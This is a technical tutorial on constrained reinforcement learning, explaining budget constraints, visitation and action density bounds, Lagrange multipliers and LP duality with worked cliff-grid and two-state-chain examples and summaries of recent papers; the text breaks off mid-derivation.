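# Limiting a learned agent's behaviour with bounds on its action probabilities and costs on its transitions

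## How a learned policy acts and what it means to constrain it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by reward. The controller, a program called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour over many attempts to increase the total. Nobody specifies the behaviour in advance, which is convenient when good behaviour is hard to describe but awkward when the designer already knows something about it, for instance that one region is off limits, or that the agent should take a certain action at least half the time in some situation. A constraint is a condition of this kind, which the behaviour has to meet whatever the reward. Stating a constraint precisely requires a vocabulary for behaviour, which usually comes from the theory of Markov decision processes.

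### The cliff grid

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A standard small example is the cliff-walking grid from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. *Cliff Walking*, the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, has four rows of twelve cells. The agent starts at the lower left (S), the goal is at the lower right (G), and the ten cells between them are a cliff (C).

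```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The state s is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions a are up, right, down and left. The transition probability τ(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. Every move succeeds on this grid, so τ is always 0 or 1. Gymnasium also offers a slippery version in which the agent sometimes slides sideways. Each step earns a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends at the goal, so the agent does best by getting there quickly without falling.

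The agent follows a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. This probability is the policy's action density. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, it is a probability density. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action in each state.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

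The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The textbook version of the grid uses no discounting (γ = 1), as R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* notes. The shortest safe route goes up once, right eleven times and down once, for a return of −13. A more cautious route along the top row takes 17 steps and returns −17. With γ = 0.9, the returns become about −7.5 and −8.3, so the shorter route is still better. For tasks that may run forever, γ must be below 1, since otherwise the return can be infinite.

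The value v(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. With γ = 1 and the shortest route, the cell above the goal has value −1, its left-hand neighbour −2, and the start −13. The Bellman equation expresses a state's value recursively as the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. The quantity q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes the action with the highest optimal q(s,a) in each state.

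### Why the reward alone may not do

In this set-up, the designer has to express everything they want through the reward. Suppose that, on the cliff grid, the agent should visit a certain cell in the top row once on its way to the goal. No bonus for entering the cell, whatever its size, produces this behaviour. Stepping out of the cell and back in takes two steps, so without discounting, a bonus above 2 leads the agent to shuttle in and out forever and never reach the goal. With a bonus of 2 or less, the agent ignores the cell because the detour to the top row adds four steps.

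The difficulty in this artificial example is general. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, want constraints because tuning the reward to get a particular behaviour in one region takes time and can cause unwanted behaviour in other regions. They prefer to keep the reward simple and state the remaining requirements separately. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, similarly complain that simple hand-made cost functions may perform poorly, elaborate ones may have no clear physical meaning, and a new environment generally needs a new one. These points are plausible, but both papers offer them as motivation, not as measurements of how much effort constraints save.

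### Where a policy spends its time

Many requirements concern how often something happens over a whole run, and for these the action probabilities in single states are not enough. The visitation density d(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If a run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, d(s) is the probability that it stops in s. The density of a state-action pair is p(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s).

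These densities satisfy a flow equation. Writing ι(s) for the probability of starting in s,

d(s) = (1 − γ)ι(s) + γ Σ p(s',a')τ(s|s',a')

where the sum runs over all states s' and actions a'. The share of time in a state is what the starting distribution puts there plus what flows in from other states, shrunk by γ.

A two-state chain from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) is small enough to work by hand. The states are L and R. In L the agent can stay or move right, and in R it can only stay. Let it start in L, let γ = 0.9, and let the policy stay in L with probability ½. The flow equation for L is

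d(L) = 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ × d(L)

so d(L) = 0.1/0.55 = 2/11, and R gets the remaining 9/11. The pairs "stay in L" and "move right" each have density 1/11. Now give the agent a reward of 1 for moving right and for every step in R, and nothing for staying in L. The average reward is then 1/11 + 9/11 = 10/11, found by multiplying each pair's density by its reward and adding. The expected return is that figure divided by 1 − γ, or about 9.1.

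We can also recover a policy from its densities, since π(a|s) = p(s,a)/d(s) wherever d(s) is positive. The post shows that even a policy that uses the whole history of a run has the same densities as some policy that uses only the current state. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing densities that satisfy the flow equation, which makes constraints much easier to write.

### Constraints, penalties and multipliers

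The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an MDP with extra cost functions. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory. The task is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected discounted total of each cost within a limit. These limits are called budget constraints, and a set of constraints is feasible if at least one policy satisfies all of them.

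Suppose each step in R uses one unit of a scarce resource, and the designer allows a discounted total of at most 5. Since the total is d(R)/(1 − γ), this means d(R) ≤ 0.5. Without the constraint, the best policy moves right at once, which gives d(R) = 0.9 and a total of 9. The best policy within the limit stays in L with probability 8/9 at each step. Its discounted total is exactly 5, and it earns an average reward of 5/9.

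The alternative is a fixed penalty, where the designer subtracts a weight c from the reward for every unit used and trains the agent on the result. If c is below 10/9, moving right at once is still best, and the agent uses 9 units. If c is above 10/9, staying in L forever is best, and the agent uses nothing and earns nothing. At exactly 10/9 every policy has the same penalised return, so training may not end at the one the designer wanted. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also concludes, using a different constraint on the chain, that even the ideal weight, known in advance, need not enforce the limit.

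The weight fails because the constrained optimum randomises, while a deterministic policy can always maximise a single combined reward. The amount of randomising can be small. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one, and the chain, with one constraint, needs one more. Some designers will still object, because random decisions are harder to explain and account for. But the post proves that even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently as the number of states grows.

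Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties across deep learning, mainly because a weight sets the rate at which the objective is traded against the requirement, whereas the designer usually wants the requirement met to a specific level. Finding the weight that produces that level takes trial and error. In one of their examples, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven full training runs. They also give a problem that no weight solves, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. With a penalty weight below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the constraint. With a weight above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes the objective larger than necessary. At a weight of 1 the two endpoints tie, and the constrained answer,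 x = arcsin ε, is not a minimum at any weight.

This failure is worse than the one in the chain, where the right policy was at least among the tied optima at c = 10/9 because the problem is linear in the visitation densities. A neural network policy brings back the curvature that causes the problem in the cosine example, so it may have both problems.

Ramirez and colleagues also object, less mathematically, that lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is visible. This seems right for non-negotiable requirements, the only ones they have in mind. They accept that a penalty may be better for a mild preference, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint met in training may fail on new data.

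The usual remedy keeps the penalty but lets training set its size. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier λ, which starts at zero and changes after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − limit))

where η is a step size. While the agent overspends, λ rises and the cost weighs more heavily. When there is slack, λ falls and the agent can attend to the reward again. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. In the chain, λ climbs towards 10/9 as long as the agent uses more than 5 units and drops back when it uses fewer. A learner that jumped to the best policy after every update would swing between using 9 units and using none, so the policy has to move gradually too. What the designer supplies is the limit of 5, and the figure of 10/9 never has to be guessed.

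### Two linear programs

We can use linear programming to explain where the multiplier comes from and why it takes the form of a change to the reward. A linear program optimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear conditions. We can write an MDP with finitely many states and actions as a linear program in two ways.

In the value program the unknowns are the values v(s):

minimise (1 − γ) Σ ι(s)v(s)

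subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ τ(s'|s,a)v(s') for every s and a

Each condition requires v(s) to be at least what the agent could get by taking action a and continuing from there. The smallest values that meet all these conditions are the optimal values.

In the density program the unknowns are the densities p(s,a):

maximise Σ p(s,a)r(s,a)

subject to the flow equation for every s, and p(s,a) ≥ 0

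This program optimises directly over how the agent divides its time. The value program and this density program are duals with the same optimum, the average reward of the best policy. De Cooman and Suykens call the value program the primal and the density program the dual, but work on CMDPs usually reverses these names. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two optima are also equal for the wider class of total-cost problems, under suitable conditions.

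A limit on behaviour is awkward to express through values, because they measure how much reward the agent will collect and don't directly measure where it goes. In the density program, such a limit is one more constraint. If the discounted average of a cost c(s,a) must be at most b, the constraint is Σ p(s,a)c(s,a) ≤ b.

Duality then determines what happens to the value program. Every condition in one program corresponds to an unknown in the other, so the new line brings in a new unknown λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on the cost. Every pair (s,a) is an unknown in the density program and a condition in the value program. If the new line charges the pair c(s,a), the price has to appear in that pair's condition, and it appears beside the reward:

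v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ τ(s'|s,a)v(s')

The objective also gains a term λb. Otherwise, the value program is the same as for an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, found the same pattern for a different family of constraints, where a new pricing term appears in the optimality equations.

In the two-state chain, the constrained value program minimises 0.1v(L) + 0.5λ. Its solution is λ = 10/9, v(L) = 0 and v(R) = −10/9, and its optimum is 5/9, the average reward we found earlier from the densities. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the average reward increases as the limit is relaxed, so raising the permitted share of time in R from 0.50 to 0.51 would increase the average reward by 0.01 × 10/9, or about 0.011.

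An upper limit of 0.95 on d(R) would have no effect, because an agent that starts in L can spend at most 0.9 of its time in R. The multiplier would be zero and the reward unchanged. If the designer instead required the agent to spend at least 0.95 of its time in R, no policy could satisfy the constraint. De Cooman and Suykens point out that the density program then has no solution and the multiplier in the value program grows without bound, so a multiplier that keeps growing during training may be a sign that the constraints are infeasible.

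### From budgets to densities and actions

Altman's book already treats a constrained problem as a linear program over visitation densities, which it calls by their older name, occupation measures, but its constraints are budgets on expected costs. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, placed limits on the density itself, for instance to keep a robot out of a dangerous area or cap the traffic on a stretch of road, and found that each limit enters the control problem as an extra term in the running cost. Their method assumes that the designer knows how the system moves. Qin and colleagues removed that assumption. Their agent learns from sampled experience, alternating between ordinary reinforcement learning on an adjusted reward and re-estimating the density. (Their densities omit the factor 1 − γ, so they add up to 10 when γ = 0.9, and a limit taken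 from their paper must be rescaled before it can be compared with the limits used here.) De Cooman and Suykens put budgets and density limits into one framework and added two kinds of constraint that they present as new: bounds on the probability of an action in a given state, and limits on the cost of moving from one state and action to the next.

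## Choosing which part of the behaviour to limit

With these two additions, a designer can limit the total of a cost over a run, visits to a state or state-action pair, the action probabilities within a state, or single transitions. An agent that learns from reward tends to use whatever freedom a limit leaves it, so the choice depends largely on what behaviour each kind of limit still allows.

### One wish written four ways

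Suppose we want the agent on the cliff grid to rarely step next to the cliff. Let the edge be the ten cells directly above the cliff. The shortest route takes 13 steps and passes through all ten. A route one row higher takes 15 steps and avoids them. We keep γ = 0.9.

We can write the wish as a budget constraint by charging 1 for every step on the edge and requiring an expected discounted total of at most 1. The shortest route costs 5.28, so the agent can't take it every time, but it can take it in 19% of runs and the higher route in the rest, which brings the average to 1. The constraint therefore lets the agent walk the whole length of the cliff more often than the "rarely" we asked for. Discounting also makes the constraint differ from the wish, because steps late in a run cost less. Coming down from the higher row for the last three edge cells costs 0.85, so the agent may do that in every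 run, whereas walking along the first three costs 2.20, which is over the limit.

With visitation density bounds, we require d(s) ≤ 0.01 in each of the ten cells. Together, these bounds allow the agent to spend one tenth of its time on the edge, the same share as the budget, but it cannot use one cell's allowance in another. On the shortest route the first edge cell has a density of 0.081, so the agent can take that route in at most 12% of runs. The agent also cannot come down for the last three cells in every run, since each of them would have a density of at least 0.025. The bounds still apply to averages over runs, and they don't limit what the agent does once it is in a cell.

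With action density bounds, we cap the probability of each action that leads onto the edge at 10%. The cap applies each time the agent chooses, but doesn't limit how often it faces the choice. The higher route passes ten cells from which the agent could step down, so at 10% each, it steps down at least once in 65% of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the cap also holds in states the agent hardly ever reaches, where a visitation density bound would have no effect on its choices.

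Transition constraints are the least suitable way to make the agent move onto the edge only rarely. We could assign a cost of 1 to each move onto the edge and limit the average cost of every state-action pair that the policy uses. Where every move succeeds, that average is either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 forbids moving onto the edge altogether. On the slippery version of the grid, a limit of 0.1 would forbid any action with more than a 10% chance of landing on the edge. That is a sensible rule, but it wouldn't limit how often the agent repeats the permitted actions, so the small chances could add up.

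To limit how often the agent visits the ten cells, a designer can use either a budget or visitation density bounds. One budget is enough if the worry is total exposure to the drop, because the cells are then interchangeable. If each cell might crumble under repeated visits, each needs its own bound.

De Cooman and Suykens group bounds on visits and bounds on actions together as limits on individual states and actions, but the two can have very different effects. Since p(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), a 10% cap on an action lets the state-action pair take up to 5% of the agent's time if the agent spends half its time in the state, and up to 0.1% if it spends a hundredth there. The agent can comply with an upper limit of 0.01 on p(s,a) by visiting the state less often, while still taking the action on every visit.

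### Visitation density bounds

The general form has a lower and an upper limit for each state or each pair:

d_L(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ d_U(s)

p_L(s,a) ≤ p(s,a) ≤ p_U(s,a)

Where the designer has no opinion, the limits are 0 and 1. Each bound adds a line to the density program, so each brings its own multiplier into the value program. De Cooman and Suykens write r_L(s,a) for the multiplier of the lower bound and r_U(s,a) for that of the upper bound, and the reward becomes

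r(s,a) + r_L(s,a) − r_U(s,a)

A state-action pair that the agent would otherwise visit too little earns a bonus, and one that it would visit too much incurs a penalty. The multipliers r_L and r_U cannot be negative, and at the optimum each is zero unless its bound is tight. The objective of the value program also gains the sum of r_U p_U − r_L p_L over all pairs, which corresponds to the term λb in the budget case. For bounds on states alone, the bonus or penalty is the same for every action in the state. Training then has to find a separate multiplier for every bounded state, whereas under a budget the designer fixes the relative costs of different states and training finds a single multiplier that scales them all.

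In the two-state chain, a penalty on R and a bonus on L have the same effect. The limit d(R) ≤ 0.5 is a visitation density bound, and its multiplier r_U(R) is the 10/9 found earlier. It lowers the reward for a step in R from 1 to −1/9, which again leaves the agent indifferent between all policies. The two densities add up to 1, so the limit d(L) ≥ 0.5 is equivalent. With that limit, the reward in R stays at 1 and each step in L earns a bonus r_L(L) of 10/9. The two modified rewards differ by 10/9 at every step, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

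### Bounds that no policy can meet

Because visitation densities are shares of a whole, the bounds have to satisfy

Σ d_L(s) ≤ 1 and Σ d_U(s) ≥ 1

with the same conditions on p_L and p_U, summed over pairs. These conditions catch slips in arithmetic. A designer who wants at least 30% of the agent's time in each of four cells has asked for 120%. But De Cooman and Suykens point out that bounds can satisfy the conditions and still be infeasible, because feasibility also depends on how the environment moves the agent around.

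A lower bound on a state's density can be impossible to meet because the state is too far from the start. On the cliff grid, the agent needs at least 13 steps to reach the goal, so even if we let it remain there after arriving, the goal's density is at most 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. No policy can meet a lower bound of 0.3 on the goal, even though that bound passes the sum condition.

The starting distribution also puts a lower limit on each state's density. By the flow equation, d(s) is never below (1 − γ)ι(s), so the start cell has a density of at least 0.1 whatever the agent does. The proofs in De Cooman and Suykens assume that a run can start in any state. This makes an upper bound of zero infeasible everywhere, so the designer has to set a small positive bound instead. In their pendulum test, the agent still sometimes visited a region it was supposed to avoid, because random starts could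 place it there.

Bounds on neighbouring cells can also conflict. Suppose the top left corner of the grid must have a density of at least 0.2, while the two cells next to it may have at most 0.01 each. The agent can enter the corner only from those cells, though it can then stay by walking into the wall. Even if every visit to the neighbours led into the corner and the agent never left, the corner's density would be only 0.9 × 0.02/0.1 = 0.18.

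A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check before training whether the bounds are feasible, using a linear program to search for densities that satisfy both the flow equation and the bounds. If the probabilities are unknown, the main warning that a bound is infeasible is a multiplier that keeps growing during training, but the multiplier of a feasible bound also grows as long as the agent hasn't found a way to comply.

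### Densities in place of cost functions

Qin and colleagues argue that with density limits, the designer doesn't have to invent a cost function. In one of their tasks, a motor must follow a reference speed without overheating. With a density limit, the designer only has to specify which temperatures are too high and how much time the motor may spend at them, not how steeply a cost should rise with temperature. The argument is convincing about the shape of the cost, but the designer still has to choose the region and the limit.

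They also claim that budget constraints are a special case of density constraints. A budget does limit a weighted sum of densities, as in the density program. But the problem they define has a separate minimum and maximum for each state, and a budget doesn't fit that form. For example, no set of separate caps on the ten edge cells allows exactly the policies that a cap on their total allows.

Translating a density bound into a cost budget works better than the reverse. If the cost is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, a budget on that cost is a density bound on that state. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that every bounded state would then need its own cost and its own value function, which is impractical for many states and impossible for a continuum. The real advantage of their method seems to be that it handles many limits at once, though each could in principle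 be a budget.

The algorithm keeps two multipliers for each state, σ₊ for the upper bound and σ₋ for the lower, and starts both at zero. In every round it replaces the reward r with r + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s), trains a policy on the modified reward with any standard method, and runs that policy to collect new experience. It then estimates the density ρ(s) by adding γᵗ for each visit to s at time t and dividing by the number of runs. Finally, it updates the multipliers by the rule given earlier for λ, using the excess over the upper bound for σ₊ and the shortfall below the lower bound for σ₋.

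The loop ends when every bound holds and every bound with slack has a multiplier of zero. In continuous spaces, the algorithm smooths the counts with a kernel and interpolates the multipliers between sampled states.

Qin and colleagues prove that if each round's policy is within ε of the best for that round's modified reward, the multipliers end up within a distance proportional to √ε of their ideal values. The proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex. Expected reward is not, so the proof strictly applies to a version of the objective with an extra regularising term. Qin and colleagues describe the constraints as guaranteed in the abstract, but add in the conclusion that the agent sometimes breaks them early in training.

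In their main experiments, Qin and colleagues compare their density method with three existing methods for budget constraints, CPO, PCPO and RCPO, over ten trials each. The largest experiment is a routing task for electric vehicles in Manhattan, with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. One constraint limits how often batteries run low, and another limits the density of vehicles at each station. These constraints conflict because longer charging crowds the stations. All four methods kept the batteries charged, but only the density method kept the stations within their limits, and it also earned the most reward. The other three methods used thresholds on expected cost, which Qin and colleagues had converted from the density limits. If the conversion combined the stations into a single total, a method could stay within that total and still overcrowd one station, and the comparison would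 partly reflect differences in the constraints each method was given.

On five standard tasks from MuJoCo and Safety Gym, where the original constraints are budgets, the density method generally earned more reward within the limits, though it trailed PCPO on one task for the first 400 updates. In the motor task, it cut the power when the motor became too hot, whereas RCPO only stopped increasing it. In a crop-spraying task with a minimum and maximum dose for each of five fields, the density method treated the largest area correctly in the fewest steps. In two variants of that task, RCPO controlled the dose about as well but took longer. RCPO also matched the density method in a Mars rover task with a single limit on time in a danger zone, which is effectively a budget. These results fit the view that density limits help most when many places each need their own limit. The higher rewards on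 the standard tasks may be due as much to the training method as to the kind of constraint.

The most detailed figures come from a delivery network in which vans had to visit every service point with at least a given density while keeping the distance short. Qin and colleagues compared their multiplier updates with a search that draws sets of multipliers at random and concentrates on the better ones. They tested nine cases, combining 10, 20 or 100 service points with a minimum density of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The updates solved all nine, taking between 1.35 and 154 seconds. The search took 162 to 527 seconds on six cases and reached the 600-second limit on the other three without solving them. In five of the six cases that both solved, the updates gave the shorter distance. With 10 service points, the distance fell from 2.91 to 2.66 when the minimum density rose from 0.1 to 0.3, although a stricter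 limit can't shorten the best route. Unless the network changed between these two cases, the policy found for 0.1 was not optimal.

### Costs that record whether something happened

A simpler way to avoid inventing a cost function is to set the cost to 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for characters in video games. They also measured how hard it is to get the same behaviour by tuning penalties.

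Roy and colleagues required an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven fixed penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, many weights worked. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did, and at 3 million steps per run the search took over a billion steps. Roy and colleagues accept that expertise or a better method than a grid search would reduce the effort somewhat.

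With a cost of this kind, the expected discounted total divided by the sum of the discount weights is the probability that the event occurs at a step drawn from the visitation density. The designer can therefore read the limit as a rate between 0 and 1. For most other costs, it is hard to know what total is reasonable. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study that had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out. Their own implementation uses a plain average over recent steps, so late steps count as much as early ones.

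An event rate is the summed visitation density of all the state-action pairs in which the event occurs, so limiting it bounds the density of a whole region at once. The blog version of *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy and Romoff, 2022) suggests limiting jumping to 10%, so that a character can jump when it has to but not all the time. Because this limit covers the whole run, the character can jump at every obstacle and nowhere else. A bound on action probabilities would instead cap jumping at 10% in each state, including at the obstacles, and the character would mostly fail to clear them at the first attempt.

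An agent can also meet a limit on a rate in ways the designer didn't intend. A 1% limit on steps in lava allows ten such steps in every thousand, but it also allows one run in a hundred to be spent entirely in lava, if runs are equally long. An agent can also lower the rate by wasting time. On the cliff grid, the shortest route spends 10 of its 13 steps on the edge, but 87 extra steps walking into a wall would bring the rate down to 10%. The reward of −1 per step discourages this. In a task with no penalty for extra steps, the designer would have to prevent it some other way.

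Roy and colleagues tested the approach in a small world called Arena. The limits were 10% for looking away from the marker, 40% for being off the ground, and 1% each for being in lava, speeding and running low on energy. The agent learned to reach the goal under any one of these limits within 3 million steps. Under all five, it met every limit but failed at the task, even after 10 million steps, because it had settled into a trivial behaviour that it couldn't leave without breaking a limit. Roy and colleagues then added another event constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The agent then met all the limits and did the task, and it learned faster when the new constraint's multiplier also scaled the ordinary reward. These results are averages over five training runs.

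The second test, OpenWorld, used a much larger map with buildings, uneven ground and pads that throw the agent into the air. It had no speed limit, allowed lava only 0.1% of the time and required success in 80% of episodes. The agent again did the task within its limits, after up to 50 million steps. Both tests are navigation tasks in which the program can easily detect the events. For a wish such as "don't behave unnaturally", most of the effort would go into writing the detector.

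### Moments and thresholds

More recent work also lets the designer choose when a constraint applies. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) dispense with the reward and describe a whole task through constraints. Each constraint limits either the probability of an event or the average of some quantity, and applies either at one chosen time step or throughout an episode. They trained a six-legged robot to stand up, requiring its joints to be in the right position only at the final step, since the poses in between didn't matter, and its body to stay off the floor throughout. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the policy then worked on the real machine without further training. None of the five hand-written rewards they tried brought the robot to the target pose, though they don't claim that no reward could.

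Despite its name, their "episode probability" formula limits the discounted share of steps at which an event occurs, rather than the chance that it occurs at all. On the cliff grid, an agent that touches the edge for one step in every run has a share of at most 0.081 but a 100% chance of touching it. To limit that chance, the designer can add a flag to the state that records whether the event has happened, and assign a cost only to the first occurrence.

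Costs are now often attached to events. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has five kinds of cost. Three depend only on whether an event occurs: exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb, or leaving the permitted area. The cost for hazards can also work this way, or it can grow with how far the agent enters the hazard. The cost for height grows with how far the agent exceeds the limit.

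Choosing a limit is still hard when it is a total rather than a rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to every task in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. On two tasks, Push and Button, returns fell to near zero under all four methods tested, so the results did not distinguish good methods from bad ones. For this reason, researchers usually set such limits separately for each task.

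Even a well-chosen limit controls only the quantity it applies to. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an exception, a cleaning task whose reward deliberately differs from the true objective. An identity specific to that task turns a hard cap on the cost into a guaranteed bound on true performance. Most designers won't have such an identity and will have to judge how closely the quantity they can count tracks the outcome they want.

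### From wish to constraint

The table matches common kinds of wish to constraints, with examples from the cliff grid.

| Kind of wish | Constraint | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit total exposure or consumption | Budget constraint | At most 1 discounted step on the edge | How the total divides between runs, cells and moments |
| Keep an event to a share of the time | Budget constraint with a cost of 0 or 1 | At most 10% of steps on the edge | Whether the events cluster, and whether idle steps dilute them |
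| Limit or guarantee visits to particular places | Visitation density bound on d(s) | At most 0.01 in each edge cell | What the agent does there |
| Limit how often an action occurs in a place | Visitation density bound on p(s,a) | At most 0.001 for stepping down from a given cell | Whether the agent avoids the place or the action |
| Shape the choice in a given situation | Action density bound | Step down with probability at most 10% | How often the situation arises |
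| Rule out certain moves | Transition constraint | No action with more than a 10% chance of landing on the edge | How often the agent makes the permitted moves |
| Meet a condition at a given moment | Budget constraint with a cost at that step only | Be at the goal at step 20 | Everything before that step |

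## Setting lower and upper bounds on action probabilities

An action density bound limits what the agent does in a state, however often it gets there. For each state and action, the designer chooses a lower limit π_L and an upper limit π_U and requires

π_L(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ π_U(a|s)

The probabilities in a state add up to 1, so in every state the limits have to satisfy

Σ π_L(a|s) ≤ 1 and Σ π_U(a|s) ≥ 1

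where the sums run over the actions. The cliff grid has four actions, so a floor of 0.3 on each would ask for 120%, and a cap of 0.2 on each would account for only 80% of the agent's choices.

For action probabilities, these conditions guarantee that some policy meets every bound, provided that no lower limit exceeds its upper limit. The designer can pick permitted probabilities in each state separately, regardless of how the environment moves the agent. The similar conditions on visitation densities could hold even when no policy met the bounds. Bounds on action probabilities can still conflict with other kinds of constraint. In the two-state chain, if the agent must move right from L with a probability of at least ½, it spends at least 9/11 of its time in R, so the designer can't also require d(R) ≤ 0.5.

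### Bounds on a single choice

Researchers had already used action density bounds in a simpler setting, the contextual bandit, before De Cooman and Suykens presented them as new. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, and its action does not affect later situations.

Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, bound the probability that a health app sends its user a prompt. They tested their method on data from HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity up to five times a day. Users may lose interest if the app sends too few prompts, and may feel overwhelmed or stop noticing if it sends too many. A standard bandit algorithm eventually sends a prompt almost always in some situations and almost never in others, even though people's routines change. Greenewald and colleagues therefore keep the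 probability of sending a prompt between two limits, which the designer sets from knowledge of the field. They don't limit the choice of which prompt to send, because it matters less to the user than the interruption.

*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) puts a lower and upper limit on the total probability of each group of actions, for example each category of content. The limits are again meant to stop the algorithm from settling on one option, which would leave each kind of user seeing only one group. They still allow personalisation. In one example, a user gets one group 75% of the time and the other 25%.

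In clinical trials, bounds also keep the data useful. Researchers can't tell whether a prompt works unless the app sometimes sends it and sometimes doesn't in comparable situations. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) starts from the statistical power the trial needs, meaning the chance of detecting an effect that exists. It looks for a minimum and a maximum probability, either of which would give this power if the app used it throughout the trial. It then proves that the trial keeps at least this power as long as every probability stays between the two, however the algorithm chooses them. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to treatments that lose their effect with repetition and regain it after a pause. On data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, its bounds kept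 the power high without reducing reward much.

The health studies impose the bounds by clipping. If the algorithm's preferred probability falls outside the permitted range, the program uses the nearest limit. In an MDP, clipping the finished policy can miss the best policy that the bounds allow, because a bound in one state can change the best action in another. Suppose the agent on the cliff grid must choose "down" with a probability of at least 5% in every cell. Without the bound, the best policy walks along the edge. Clipping that policy keeps it on the edge, with a 40% chance of falling on each crossing (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Walking one row higher reduces that chance to about 2.6%, because a step down only lands the agent on the edge, where it can climb back up 95% of the time. To find this safer route, the training method has to take the bounds into account when it calculates the value of each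 cell. De Cooman and Suykens do this through the reward.

### Deriving the changed reward

In the density program, the policy is the ratio p(s,a)/d(s). A limit on a ratio isn't linear, but multiplying through by d(s) makes it so:

d(s)π_L(a|s) ≤ p(s,a) ≤ d(s)π_U(a|s)

The designer fixes π_L and π_U in advance, so each side is now a fixed number times an unknown. Dividing by d(s) recovers the original bounds wherever d(s) is positive.

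As with visitation density bounds, the lower and upper limits get multipliers r_L(s,a) and r_U(s,a). We multiply the slack in each bound by its multiplier and add the results to the objective:

Σ p(s,a)r(s,a) + Σ r_L(s,a)[p(s,a) − d(s)π_L(a|s)] + Σ r_U(s,a)[d(s)π_U(a|s) − p(s,a)]

Next we collect everything that multiplies p(s,a). The reward gains r_L(s,a) and loses r_U(s,a), exactly as before. The terms that contain the limits behave differently. A visitation density bound has a fixed limit p_U(s,a), so the product r_U p_U is the same whatever the policy does, and it ends up in the objective of the value program. Here the limit comes with a factor d(s), which is the sum of p(s,a) over the actions in the state. The product therefore becomes part of the reward for every action in that state, and the changed reward is

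r(s,a) + r_L(s,a) − r_U(s,a) − Σ r_L(s,ã)π_L(ã|s) + Σ r_U(s,ã)π_U(ã|s)

where ã runs over all the actions available in s. Nothing is left over for the objective of the value program, which stays as it was for the unconstrained MDP.

The two sums are the same for every action in a state, so they don't affect which action is best there. They do affect how much it is worth to be in the state. To see how, we can average the whole change over the policy's own choices, which gives

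Σ r_L(s,a)[π(a|s) − π_L(a|s)] + Σ r_U(s,a)[π_U(a|s) − π(a|s)]

The sums in effect cancel the penalty for taking a capped action as often as the cap allows, so a policy that takes it exactly that often has no net penalty. A policy that takes the action more often is penalised only for the excess, and one that takes it less often receives a net bonus.

### A cap of 70% on the better action

The smallest example has one state and one decision. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and the agent may take the first with probability at most 0.7. Its best policy takes the first action with probability 0.7, for an expected reward of 0.7.

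Let x be the multiplier r_U of the cap. The first action loses x, and both actions gain the refund of 0.7x. The changed rewards are therefore

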